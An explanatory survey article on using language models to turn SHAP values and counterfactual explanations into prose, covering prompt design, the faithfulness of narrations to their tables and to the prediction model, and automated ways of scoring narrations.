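# Language Models as Narrators of Other Explanation Methods, and How Faithful Their Prose Is

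## What does a language model do when it narrates an explanation?

In explainable AI, narration is the use of a language model to turn the output of an explanation method into prose. Banks, schools and employers use machine learning to estimate how likely an applicant is to default, a student to fail or an employee to leave. The more accurate models are often too complex for anyone to see why a person got a particular score. A random forest, for instance, combines the votes of many decision trees. Explanation methods take such a model and one of its predictions and return an account of that prediction, usually a table with a number for each input. Most loan applicants, unlike analysts, can't work with such a table, so since 2023 researchers have used large language models to write it up for them.

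Two models are involved. The prediction model produces the score, and the explanation method returns a table or other output, which is the underlying explanation. The narrator is the language model that turns this explanation into text, called the narration. The narrator has no access to the prediction model, so it writes about the score using only its prompt and whatever its training data contained about loans and borrowers in general.

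A language model that explains its own answers is doing something different from narration. *WT5?!* (2020), for example, fine-tuned T5, a language model that treats every task as text in and text out, to explain its own predictions. The same model answers and explains, and no explanation method has produced a separate account of the answer. Narration starts from such an account, so anyone who has the table can check the prose against it.

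Some systems fall in between. Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) trained a language model called MaNtLE on thousands of synthetic classification tasks to describe another classifier's rationale from a batch of its predictions. As in narration, MaNtLE explains another model, but no explanation method has run first, so it must infer the pattern itself. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) separates such work from narration and cites the criticism that its faithfulness to the prediction model is harder to control.

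*Tell Me a Story!* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) describes an image classifier that labelled a photograph of a lighthouse as a missile. Blurring a cloud in the picture changed the label. GPT-4 attributed the mistake to the lighthouse's elongated shape when it wasn't told about the blurring, but when it was told, it wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. Both explanations read well, but only the second uses evidence about this classifier. Even so, GPT-4 added the comparison to a trail itself, since the blurring showed that the cloud affected the label but not why.

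### SHAP values and counterfactuals

In most of this work, the underlying explanation is a table of SHAP values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a payoff among players according to what each contributes. In SHAP, the players are the features of one input, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for that input and its average prediction.

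Let $F$ be the set of features, and let $f_x(S)$ be the model's expected output given only the features in a subset $S$. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The sum is therefore the average change from revealing $i$, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time.

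The averaging is needed because, in most models, an input's contribution depends on which inputs are already known. Suppose a credit model has only two inputs, the length of the loan and the balance of the checking account, and predicts a 0.35 risk of default on average. For one applicant, the expected prediction is 0.53 given the loan length alone, 0.45 given the balance alone and 0.67 given both. Loan length adds 0.18 if it comes first and 0.22 if it comes second, which averages to 0.20. The balance adds 0.10 or 0.14, which averages to 0.12.

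Those two values and the starting point add up to the prediction: 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.67. This always holds. With $\phi_0$ as the base value, the model's average output,

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in F} \phi_i$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, though additivity is the more common name. They proved that only one way of assigning additive contributions satisfies it together with two other conditions. An absent feature must get zero, and a feature's value must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination. Exact computation takes a lot of compute because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, so twenty features give about a million. In practice, people approximate the values or use a faster algorithm for a particular type of model, such as TreeSHAP for random forests.

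A SHAP value is an average over what the model would expect with other features unknown, so a value of +0.20 for loan length doesn't mean that a shorter loan would lower the risk by 0.20. Counterfactual explanations deal with changes directly. Each one is a changed version of the input for which the prediction model would give a different result, such as the same loan application with a shorter term, if the model would accept it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discussed such explanations as a way for people to understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones.

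### An invented loan applicant

In an invented example, an applicant asks for a 48-month loan. A model with four features predicts a 0.70 risk of default, compared with its average prediction of 0.35, and the lender refuses the loan.

| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | | 0.35 |
| Loan duration | 48 months | +0.20 |
| Checking account balance | low | +0.12 |
| Savings | low | +0.08 |
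| Credit history | "critical" | −0.05 |
| Predicted risk of default | | 0.70 |

A correct narration of the table could run like this:

> The model estimates your risk of default at 70%, twice its average estimate of 35%. The 48-month length of the loan raised it most. Your low checking account balance and, to a smaller degree, your low savings also raised it. Your credit history, which is recorded as "critical", lowered the risk slightly, but not enough to offset the other three factors.

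The text gives the order of importance, the directions and the values correctly. It gives no reasons, such as why a long loan should be risky, because the table contains none.

Real models do produce rows like the one for credit history, though it looks like a misprint and a reader (or a language model) could easily "correct" it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) includes a very similar applicant from German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany: 48 months, a checking balance under 200 marks, a "critical" credit history and a predicted risk of 70%. The history counted in that applicant's favour too, and over 40% of the applicants the model approved had the same label.

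### From prediction to text

First, a prediction model, usually a random forest in these studies, returns a probability, and a threshold turns that probability into a decision. SHAP then assigns every feature a number for that one prediction.

A real table can have dozens of rows, so the developer next sorts the features by absolute SHAP value and tells the narrator to cover only the top few. Sorting by absolute value keeps strong factors whether they raise or lower the prediction. For the invented applicant, keeping only the top three features removes the credit history, the one factor in the applicant's favour. The numbers also no longer add up, because the base value of 0.35 plus the three remaining contributions makes 0.75, while the model predicted 0.70.

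The developer then assembles the prompt. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) uses a layout that later work largely follows. The prompt states the goal, briefly explains what SHAP values mean, describes the dataset and what the model predicts, gives the table and the predicted probability, and sets rules for content and format.

| Prompt | Features to cover | Comparison supplied | Length limit | Also asks for |
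|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martens and colleagues | those with the highest absolute SHAP values | none | 8 sentences | a plausible story, a closing summary |
| Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues | top 4 | average over the training data | 10 sentences | short suggestions why each feature had its effect |
| Van den Bulck and colleagues | top 3 | average or distribution among accepted applicants | 250 words | what the person should do next |

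The prompt has to include the applicant's actual values because SHAP numbers alone give the narrator too little to write about. From +0.20, it can only write that loan duration raised the risk. To write "48 months" it needs the value, and to call that "long" it needs something to compare the value with. Van den Bulck and colleagues supply figures for accepted applicants, which they consider more relevant to someone who was turned down, and the narration of the German Credit case compares 48 months with an average of around 18. But the SHAP values in the same prompt measure distance from the model's average prediction, so the reader gets a comparison with successful applicants alongside a ranking based on a comparison with everyone.

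The sign of a SHAP value depends on which outcome is being explained. In a model that predicts either default or repayment, a feature that pushes towards default has a positive value for default and an equally large negative value for repayment. A narrator that mixes up the two outcomes would reverse the direction of every effect. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues therefore supply values for only one outcome and instruct the narrator to describe every effect relative to that outcome.

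The rules about content differ most. Martens and colleagues ask for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made its prediction. Van den Bulck and colleagues forbid SHAP values in the text and ask for the ranking and direction in words. Some of these instructions call for things that no SHAP table contains, such as advice or the reason a feature matters in the world. When a narration includes either, the language model may simply be following its prompt.

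The language model then writes the text, usually in a single pass. Martens and colleagues used the first response rather than choosing among several. In He and Martens's newer set-up, other programs check the draft and send it back to the narrator for revision.

### From templates to GPT-4

People turned explanations into text before large language models could. The simplest method is a template, a fixed sentence with gaps for the feature names and numbers. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, generated text from the output of LIME, an older method that also assigns weights to features. Readers rated the text higher than the version without generated language, but the results of a comprehension test were less clear.

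The next step was to train a language model to narrate explanations. In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei collected expert-written explanations, each paired with the numbers it described. They converted the numerical explanations into strings of text and fine-tuned two smaller language models, BART and T5, to produce the prose. At this stage, the aim was only to summarize the numbers.

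GPT-4 removed the need for training examples. In 2023 Martens and colleagues introduced XAIstories, which rely on a prompt alone. SHAPstories narrate SHAP tables, and Martens and colleagues tried them on football matches, student grades and German Credit. CFstories narrate counterfactuals for images, like the cloud beside the lighthouse. A program splits the picture into labelled segments and blurs them one at a time until the classifier changes its answer, and the prompt then names the segment and the two classes. An earlier dialogue system, TalkToModel, could already answer questions such as which features mattered most, but it gave short replies rather than a connected account. Martens and colleagues also surveyed readers, and most liked the XAIstories.

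One of the paper's own examples shows that fluent narration can hide a factual error. The SHAPstory for a rejected German Credit applicant says the person lives in "their own house", but the feature table printed above it lists the housing as rented. The paper doesn't mention the discrepancy. A template that copies its values from the table could not have made this mistake, and researchers only later began to measure how often narrators make it.

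Most of the prompt designs above come from one group at the University of Antwerp, and each builds on the one before. They agree about what belongs in a prompt partly for that reason, not because several teams reached the same answer independently.

### Description and narrative

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of text about a SHAP table. A description lists the relevant features as facts, without context. A narrative is a structured account that relates the features to each other and explains why the prediction came about. The paper presents one credit example in both forms. The description goes through the features in order, giving each one's value and SHAP contribution to two decimals, with no indication of whether a plus sign is good or bad for the applicant. In the narrative, the credit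 amount pushes towards bad risk, the applicant's age pushes the other way, and the smaller factors decide the outcome.

Cedro and Martens list four properties that distinguish a narrative from a description, and try to measure them: continuous structure, cause and effect, fluency and varied vocabulary. For continuity, they shuffle the sentences and measure how much harder the text becomes for a language model to predict (its perplexity), since shuffling should disrupt a story more than a list. In the credit example, perplexity rises by 52% for the narrative and 40% for the description. The difference is in the expected direction but modest, and it comes from one pair of texts and one random shuffle.

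Causal statements in a narration can be about the model's arithmetic or about the world, and only the first kind can be checked against SHAP values. "The three negative factors outweighed your credit history" is about the arithmetic and can be checked against the invented applicant's table. In the real German Credit case, the narrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote that a low checking balance "signals limited financial cushion", which may well be true but is a claim about the world. The narrative by Cedro and Martens consists almost entirely of the first kind. SHAPstories use the second kind freely, and one suggests that a student's poor health could be affecting their ability to focus.

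Telling an explanation as a story can also introduce a false sequence, even when it adds no claim about the world. In the narrative in Cedro and Martens, the model starts "by looking at" the credit amount and then considers the applicant's age. No such sequence exists, because SHAP values average over every possible order of the features so that none comes first.

Developers want narratives partly because people were already writing them. Martens and colleagues point to work in finance and fraud detection where experts put SHAP charts into words by hand, which is slow. They also cite science communication research which found that lay readers process narratives faster than logical or scientific descriptions, remember them better and find them more persuasive. That persuasiveness is also a risk, because a narrative can persuade readers even when it doesn't match the table it describes.

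EU law also provides a good argument against handing an applicant a bare SHAP table. Article 12 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, requires information to be given in clear and plain language, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation". These provisions are a much weaker argument for narrative over description, because the plain description of the invented applicant above is also clear, without a story about why long loans go wrong.

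The data scientists surveyed by Martens and colleagues were divided about the stories. One said that checking a finished story against the numbers is easier than writing one from scratch, and another thought the stories could help word a rejection to a customer. Five objected that the stories made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct, and one wrote that the narrative was "postulating beyond the facts".

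## What does a narration have to be faithful to?

The "facts" in that last objection could be the numbers in the SHAP table or the way the prediction model works. The table can be wrong about the model, and a narration that repeats it exactly will then be wrong too. Faithfulness therefore has two layers. The underlying explanation should describe what the prediction model does, and the narration should match that explanation.

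Giorgi and Silvestri (2025), in *eXplainable AI Narratives*, write the process as two functions. In slightly simplified notation:

$$e = g(f, x) \qquad\qquad \varepsilon = h(p, x, e)$$

Here $g$ is the explanation method, $f$ is the prediction model, $x$ is one input, and $e$ is the underlying explanation. The narrator is $h$, its prompt is $p$, and the narration is $\varepsilon$. Only $g$ takes $f$ as an input, so if $g$ gets the model wrong, the narrator can't detect the error.

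Most research on narration measures whether the prose matches the explanation and assumes that the explanation matches the model. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues "generally assume the SHAP table is correct", and a narration that matches the table also matches the model only if that assumption holds. He and Martens make the same assumption. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, separate the two questions more explicitly. In their system, a language model answers users' questions by calling explanation tools and putting the results into words. Its answers preserved the tool's output in 93.6% of cases for a sentiment classifier and 91.5% for a heart-rate model. The researchers wrote the 71 correct tool outputs for this test by hand, so the scores don't depend on whether any real explanation method is right about its model.

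### A feature the model never uses

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example that shows how the first layer can fail while the second holds. A model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. Suppose $x_1$ is a missed payment in a bank's own records, $x_2$ is the same missed payment in a credit bureau's records, and an output of 1 is a refusal. For the applicant, both inputs are 1.

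SHAP needs the model's expected output when only some of the features are known, which can be calculated in two ways. Conditional SHAP averages the model's output over the people who share the known values. Interventional SHAP fixes the known values and fills in the other features from the whole dataset, as if they were independent of the known ones.

| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
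|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. Everyone with a 1 in the bureau's records also has a 1 in the bank's, so the conditional expectation is 1. The interventional calculation leaves out this link, and the model doesn't use $x_2$, so the expectation stays at 0.5.

Averaging over the two possible orders, as in any Shapley value, gives for the interventional version

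$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)] = 0.5 \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\,[(0.5-0.5)+(1-1)] = 0$$

and for the conditional version

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[(1-0.5)+(1-1)] = 0.25 \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\,[(1-0.5)+(1-1)] = 0.25$$

A narrator given the conditional table could write that the bureau's record "contributed half" of the difference from the average. That would match the table, but the model never uses the bureau's record. An applicant who believed the narration might spend weeks getting the bureau's entry removed, and the model would still return 1.

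Adding up the numbers wouldn't expose the problem, because both tables start at 0.5 and end at 1. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof doesn't rule it out either, because the proof covers how to divide the credit once the expected outputs are fixed, not how to calculate those outputs. In the conditional version, learning $x_2$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so $x_2$ gets a share of the credit under the Shapley rules even though the model doesn't use it.

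Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional version is the wrong one for explaining a model. But Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used interventional ones only as an approximation that is easier to compute. If Janzing and colleagues are right, the approximation is the correct version, and researchers who tried to bring the software closer to the definition were making it worse.

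### True to the model or true to the data

Exact copies are rare in real data, but correlated features are common and cause a milder form of the same problem. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from a US health survey of 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index zero credit, while conditional SHAP gave it some and reduced the credit given to the other features.

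Chen and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in every setting. They argue that the right version depends on whether someone wants to learn about the model or about the world the data came from, and they tested one case of each.

For the model, they used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, set the top ones to their averages one after another, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. This confirms that interventional values describe the model, but the test favours that ranking almost by construction. In a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the interventional SHAP value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the output falls when feature $i$ moves to its average.

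To illustrate faithfulness to the world, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model used only some of the genes in each correlated group, so it left out genes that mattered. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the true 40 because it also gave credit to genes the model had skipped. This can also help in an audit when a lender removes a sensitive feature such as ethnicity but the model reconstructs it from other features, because conditional SHAP can still give the removed feature credit.

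The problem with the interventional version is that it runs the model on combinations of features that never occur. In the copied-feature example, it includes an applicant with a missed payment at the bank and none at the bureau. This does no harm when the model returns $x_1$, but suppose a second model multiplies the two inputs instead. It makes the same prediction as the first model for every real applicant, since the inputs always match. Yet its interventional values for the refused applicant are 0.25 and 0.25, not 0.5 and 0, solely because the two models treat applicants who don't exist differently.

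Defenders of the interventional version can reply that the models really are different, and that an applicant whose bureau record alone was corrected would notice, because only the second model would then accept them. Critics can reply that nobody trained or tested either model on such a person. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, shows that the dispute continues. Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional values for almost all uses, while Aas, Jullum and Løland object that in risk management these values give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. The taxonomy also cites a catalogue of at least four distinct quantities called Shapley values. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to combine the two main versions by splitting each value into parts, so that a user can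 see how much comes from the model and how much from links between features.

The interventional version seems better for a refused loan applicant, who wants to know what this lender's model did. The conditional table is still true of the data, since knowing only the bureau's record would have changed the expected decision. But 0.25 doesn't measure how much the model used that record, and the word "contributed" suggests that it does. If the prompt doesn't specify the version, the narrator has no basis for choosing the accurate wording.

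### When explanation methods disagree

SHAP is one of many explanation methods, and others can give different accounts of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Almost all of them, 22, almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One recalled a loan denial for which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. If a narrator turned each explanation into a faithful letter, the two letters would contradict each other.

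Nearly all the interviewees thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features came out on top, in what order and in which direction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $E_a$ and $E_b$ have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement}(E_a, E_b, k) = \frac{|\text{top}(E_a, k) \cap \text{top}(E_b, k)|}{k}$$

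Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if both methods put it in the same position, and sign agreement counts it only if both give it the same direction. For the invented applicant in the previous section, SHAP put loan duration first, checking balance second and savings third, all raising the risk. Suppose another method put duration first, savings second and checking balance third, with only checking balance lowering the risk. Feature agreement would be 3 of 3, sign agreement 2 of 3 and rank agreement 1 of 3. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues later adapted these measures to compare a narration with its table.

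Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in the input. They first explained a neural network's predictions on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of features were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, the dataset used in many narration studies, possibly because its twenty features allow more ways to differ. They disagreed most on news articles, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position.

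LIME and SHAP did agree closely on images when both worked with large segments of the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Many of the worst pairings involved gradient methods, which don't apply to random forests, the usual prediction models in narration research. Some disagreement is also harmless, because the methods measure different things. LIME fits a simple linear model around one input, while SHAP averages over combinations of features. But if a narrator presents both results as "what raised your risk", the reader can't see that difference, and the results seem to contradict each other.

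In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. When SHAP was one of the options, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time. But in 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. SHAP's popularity in narration research is therefore weak evidence that its tables are right.

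*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the prediction model so that explanation methods agree about it more. This may reduce confusion for users, but it changes the model being explained, and two methods can agree and both be wrong. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that LIME and SHAP can be unstable and open to manipulation, including "fairwashing", in which a biased model comes with explanations that make it look fair. A language model narrating such an explanation would repeat the misleading account in fluent prose.

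### Four combinations of right and wrong

Each layer can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The table below applies them to the copied-feature example and treats the conditional values as wrong, since the applicant wants to know what the model used. The combination of wrong values and an unfaithful narration has two rows, because a narration that departs from wrong values may be true or false.

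| SHAP values for bank and bureau records | Narration | Matches the table? | True of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | Only the bank's record counted. | yes | yes |
| 0.5 and 0 | Both records counted. | no | no |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | Both records counted equally. | yes | no |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | Only the bureau's record counted. | no | no |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | Only the bank's record counted. | no | yes |

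In the last row, the narrator "corrects" a bad table and happens to be right about the model. A check against the table would still count this as an error. That is reasonable, because the narrator had no evidence for its correction and the next one could just as easily be wrong.

He and Martens found a case where the narrator contradicted its table. In the table, a lack of family support raised one student's predicted chance of success, but the narrator wrote that it lowered the chance, as most people would expect. This is an error in the second layer. Whether the narration also misdescribed the model depends on whether the table was right, which He and Martens didn't test.

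Such cases are one reason it's a mistake to multiply the two accuracy rates. Suppose an explanation method returns a correct table for 900 of 1,000 applicants, and 950 of the 1,000 narrations match their tables. Multiplying 90% by 95% gives 855 cases where both layers are right, but this assumes that mismatches are equally common for correct and incorrect tables. If all 50 mismatches fell on correct tables, both layers would be right in only 850 cases. If all 50 fell on incorrect tables, the number would be 900, and if each of those mismatches also happened to correct the table's error, 950 narrations would be true of the model.

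The mismatches probably aren't spread evenly, because He and Martens list counterintuitive tables as one of the main causes of unfaithful first drafts. If counterintuitive tables are more often wrong, the narrator's mistakes will cluster on tables that were already bad. But a counterintuitive table can also be right, like the one in which a "critical" credit history counted in an applicant's favour. That result came from a real model and has a sensible explanation in the data, so a narrator that reversed it would make a correct account wrong.

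A more basic obstacle is that the first rate is usually unknown. Krishna and colleagues note that some researchers compare explanations with the true importance of each feature, but that this is rarely available for a complex model. Another test retrains the model with and without the features that an explanation ranks highest. That requires access to the model, and it would fail on the copied feature anyway, because a model retrained without the bank's record could use the bureau's instead and lose no accuracy.

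### Faithful or merely plausible

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues define as how convincing an explanation is to its user. Under the narrower definition used by He and Martens, an explanation is plausible if its reasons are logical and fit what people know about the subject. On either definition, a narration can have one quality without the other. The sentence about family support was plausible but didn't match its table. A statement that a "critical" credit history lowered an applicant's risk would be faithful but implausible.

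Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues imagine a misleading table in which exercise appears to harm health, so the narrator has to find a reason. Such a result could come from a narrator that misread the table, a faulty explanation method, or a prediction model that learned something absurd. In the last case, the implausible narration is useful because it reveals a problem with the model that a more sensible narration would hide.

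Good prose isn't evidence of faithfulness either. Cedro and Martens found that repetitive text that explains nothing can score as well as or better than real explanations on standard language metrics based on word frequencies or on how predictable each word is. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), which adapts narrations to different audiences, also distinguishes explanations that persuade users from those that stay aligned with the evidence about the model.

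*A Survey on Explainable AI Narratives based on Large Language Models* (Silvestri, Vineis and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic review of this research. It treats language models as translators of explanations rather than as explainers, and sorts evaluations of narrations into three dimensions. He and Martens give these as faithfulness to the explainer, linguistic realization (such as fluency) and human utility (such as whether the text suits the way its readers think). Plausibility doesn't fit neatly into any one of them, though it probably affects utility most. None of the three measures whether the explainer is right about the prediction model. This follows from treating narration as translation, because a good translation keeps the errors of the original.

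### The case for measuring one layer

Measuring the second layer alone is still useful because the table gives researchers a definite answer to check against, which they usually lack for the model itself. They can automate the comparison and run it on every narration before anyone reads it. If the prose contradicts the table, the developer also knows to fix the narrator rather than the explanation method.

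Separate measurement also suits systems with replaceable parts. Nguyen and colleagues put their language model into TalkToModel, an older dialogue system, and left its explanation tools unchanged. They could then test the language model without debating which explanation method is best. If researchers had to settle that question before every study of narration, most of the studies would never start.

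A high score supports only the claim that the narration matches the table, but the applicant asked about the decision. In the copied-feature example, a narrator could score 100% with the conditional table and tell every refused applicant that the bureau's record counted for half. If the developer switched to interventional values, the narrator could score 100% again, but this time its account of the model would be true.

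## How can a narration be checked against the explanation?

Burton and colleagues checked a sample of their generated texts by hand, but a bank that sends out thousands of letters can't check each one by hand. Since 2024, researchers have automated the comparison in two main ways. Some have a language model turn the narration back into a table, which ordinary code then compares with the original. Others give a language model the narration and the explanation and ask it for a score.

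### Turning the prose back into a table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues built a check of the first kind. Once the narrator has written its text, a second language model, the extraction model, receives the narration, a description of the dataset, and the names and descriptions of the prediction model's features. It doesn't receive the SHAP values, so it can't copy the right answers from them. For each feature that the narration mentions, it returns:

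- the rank, meaning the feature's place in the order of importance, whatever its direction
- the sign, +1 if the feature raised the predicted probability and −1 if it lowered it
- the value, such as 48 months, or a blank if the text doesn't state one
- the reason the narration gives for the feature's effect, if it gives one.

A program then compares the ranks, signs and values with the table. This step uses no language model, so the same list always gets the same score. The last item can't be checked this way because the table contains no reasons, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity as a separate measure for it.

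Suppose the narrator had written this about the invented loan applicant:

> The model estimates your risk of default at 70%. Your low checking account balance raised it most, followed by the 36-month length of the loan. Your savings also raised it, and your credit history, recorded as "critical", raised it slightly.

A correct extraction would give the following list, shown here next to the table's entries.

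| Feature | Rank: table / narration | Sign: table / narration | Value: table / narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan duration | 1 / 2 | + / + | 48 / 36 months |
| Checking account balance | 2 / 1 | + / + | low / low |
| Savings | 3 / 3 | + / + | low / not stated |
| Credit history | 4 / 4 | − / + | critical / critical |

Let $n$ be the number of features in the list. For each feature $j$, let $x_j$ be the extracted rank, sign or value and $x_j^*$ the correct one. The function $\delta$ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, and $m$ is the number of blanks. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues calculate accuracy as

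$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{x_j \neq \varnothing} \delta(x_j, x_j^*)$$

The faulty narration scores 2/4 for rank because it swaps the top two features. It scores 3/4 for sign because it says credit history raised the risk, when it lowered it. Its value accuracy is 2/3 because one of the three values it states, the loan's length, is wrong.

He and Martens use almost the same procedure but count a blank as correct:

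$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(m + \sum_{x_j \neq \varnothing} \delta(x_j, x_j^*)\Bigr)$$

This gives the same narration 3/4 for values. The difference grows when a narration states few values. A text that gives one value out of four and gets it wrong scores 0% under the first formula and 75% under the second. A text with no values has no score under the first formula, because the denominator is zero, and scores 100% under the second. Both groups let the narrator decide which values to state, so neither wants to penalize omissions. But He and Martens's formula lets a vague narrator outscore a specific one, and the value accuracies in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

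Rank accuracy is also harder to interpret than it looks. Both groups point out that the formula counts two errors when two features change places. It also ignores how far a feature has moved, so the narration would still have scored 2/4 if it had swapped the most and least important features instead of the top two. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest Kendall's tau as an alternative, which subtracts the number of feature pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order and divides by the total number of pairs. With four features there are six pairs, so swapping the top two reverses one pair and gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, while swapping the first and last reverses five and gives about −0.67.

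Averages over features can also make a narrator look safer than it is. If each narration covers four features, a sign accuracy of 97.5% means an average of one wrong direction in every ten narrations. If each error falls in a different letter, one applicant in ten gets a letter that reverses the direction of a feature's effect.

### How often the extraction itself goes wrong

The score is only useful if the extraction model extracts the narration's claims correctly. To see whether the method misses faulty narrations, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the top four features, had GPT-4o narrate the shuffled tables, and compared the narrations with the original tables. The method flagged all 60. To look for false alarms, they ran it on 60 narrations written by their own team. It flagged eight, of which seven contained real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to yield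 a rank or sign, and one was a false alarm. The researchers treated the 52 unflagged narrations as correct, which makes one false alarm in 53 correct narrations.

Both results are encouraging, but the tests were fairly easy. A shuffle that changes anything moves at least two features, and the method needs to catch only one error to flag the text, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would miss a single reversed direction in an otherwise correct narration. Even for heavily damaged narrations, zero misses in 60 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues inferred from the first test that the 52 unflagged human narrations were correct, but nobody established this independently. They write that more thorough experiments are needed to measure the error rates precisely.

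He and Martens found extraction mistakes with all five language models they tried. These mistakes were false alarms about faithful narrations, so the reported accuracy was lower than the true accuracy. Ambiguous wording is one cause. Most narrations mention features in order of importance, so the order of mention is a good clue to rank. But an extraction model that relied on it would put savings first in "Your savings and the length of your loan both raised your risk, the loan length far more," which ranks loan length higher. Other sentences give no ranking at all, such as "Your balance and your loan length both weighed heavily." Marking this sentence wrong is harsh because it says nothing false, but a reader can't get the order from it either. He and Martens later reduced these mistakes by having several extraction models vote.

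They chose not to look for missed errors because checking every unflagged narration by hand would have taken too long, and they cite the earlier result of no misses in 60. But that result came from GPT-4o, which wasn't one of their five extraction models. In their main experiments, the same language model also wrote each revised narration and extracted the information from it. The model may correctly interpret its own sentence even when most people would find it confusing, and the check would then pass it.

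Scores also vary randomly between runs. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ran the whole procedure four times with the narrator and the extraction model both at temperature zero, the setting that should make their output most repeatable. With GPT-4o as narrator, average rank accuracy still ranged from 0.904 to 0.975. A difference of a few points between two narrators in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

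### False statements that score 100%

Even a perfect extraction covers only the items on its list. Suppose the average loan in the lender's data runs for 20 months, and the narrator writes this:

> The model estimates your risk of default at 90%. The 48-month length of the loan, which is shorter than average, raised it most. Your low checking account balance and low savings raised it too, in that order. Your "critical" credit history lowered it slightly. Your job also counted against you.

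All four ranks, signs and values match the table, so the text scores 100% on every measure used by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues. But it gets three other things wrong: the predicted risk was 70%, a 48-month loan is longer than average, and the model has no feature for the applicant's job. The measures miss the first two errors because the list has no entry for the probability or for comparisons with an average. They miss the third because the formula leaves out any extracted feature that isn't among the prediction model's inputs. He and Martens describe a feature missing from the table as a faithfulness problem, but their accuracy formula has no separate penalty for it.

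Narrations often compare a value with an average, as the German Credit letter from Van den Bulck and colleagues does. A developer could add such comparisons and the predicted probability to the list, since the prompt supplies the correct figures for both. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues intend their measures to be replaceable. But the program can catch only the types of error that someone has foreseen and added.

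Comparing the text with a human-written one requires no such list. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared 60 narrations by GPT-4o with 60 by people, using an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors of numbers that point in similar directions when the texts have similar content. For 42 of the 60 human texts, the closest match was the GPT-4o narration of the same table. With BLEURT, an older similarity measure used in earlier narration research, this was true for 29.

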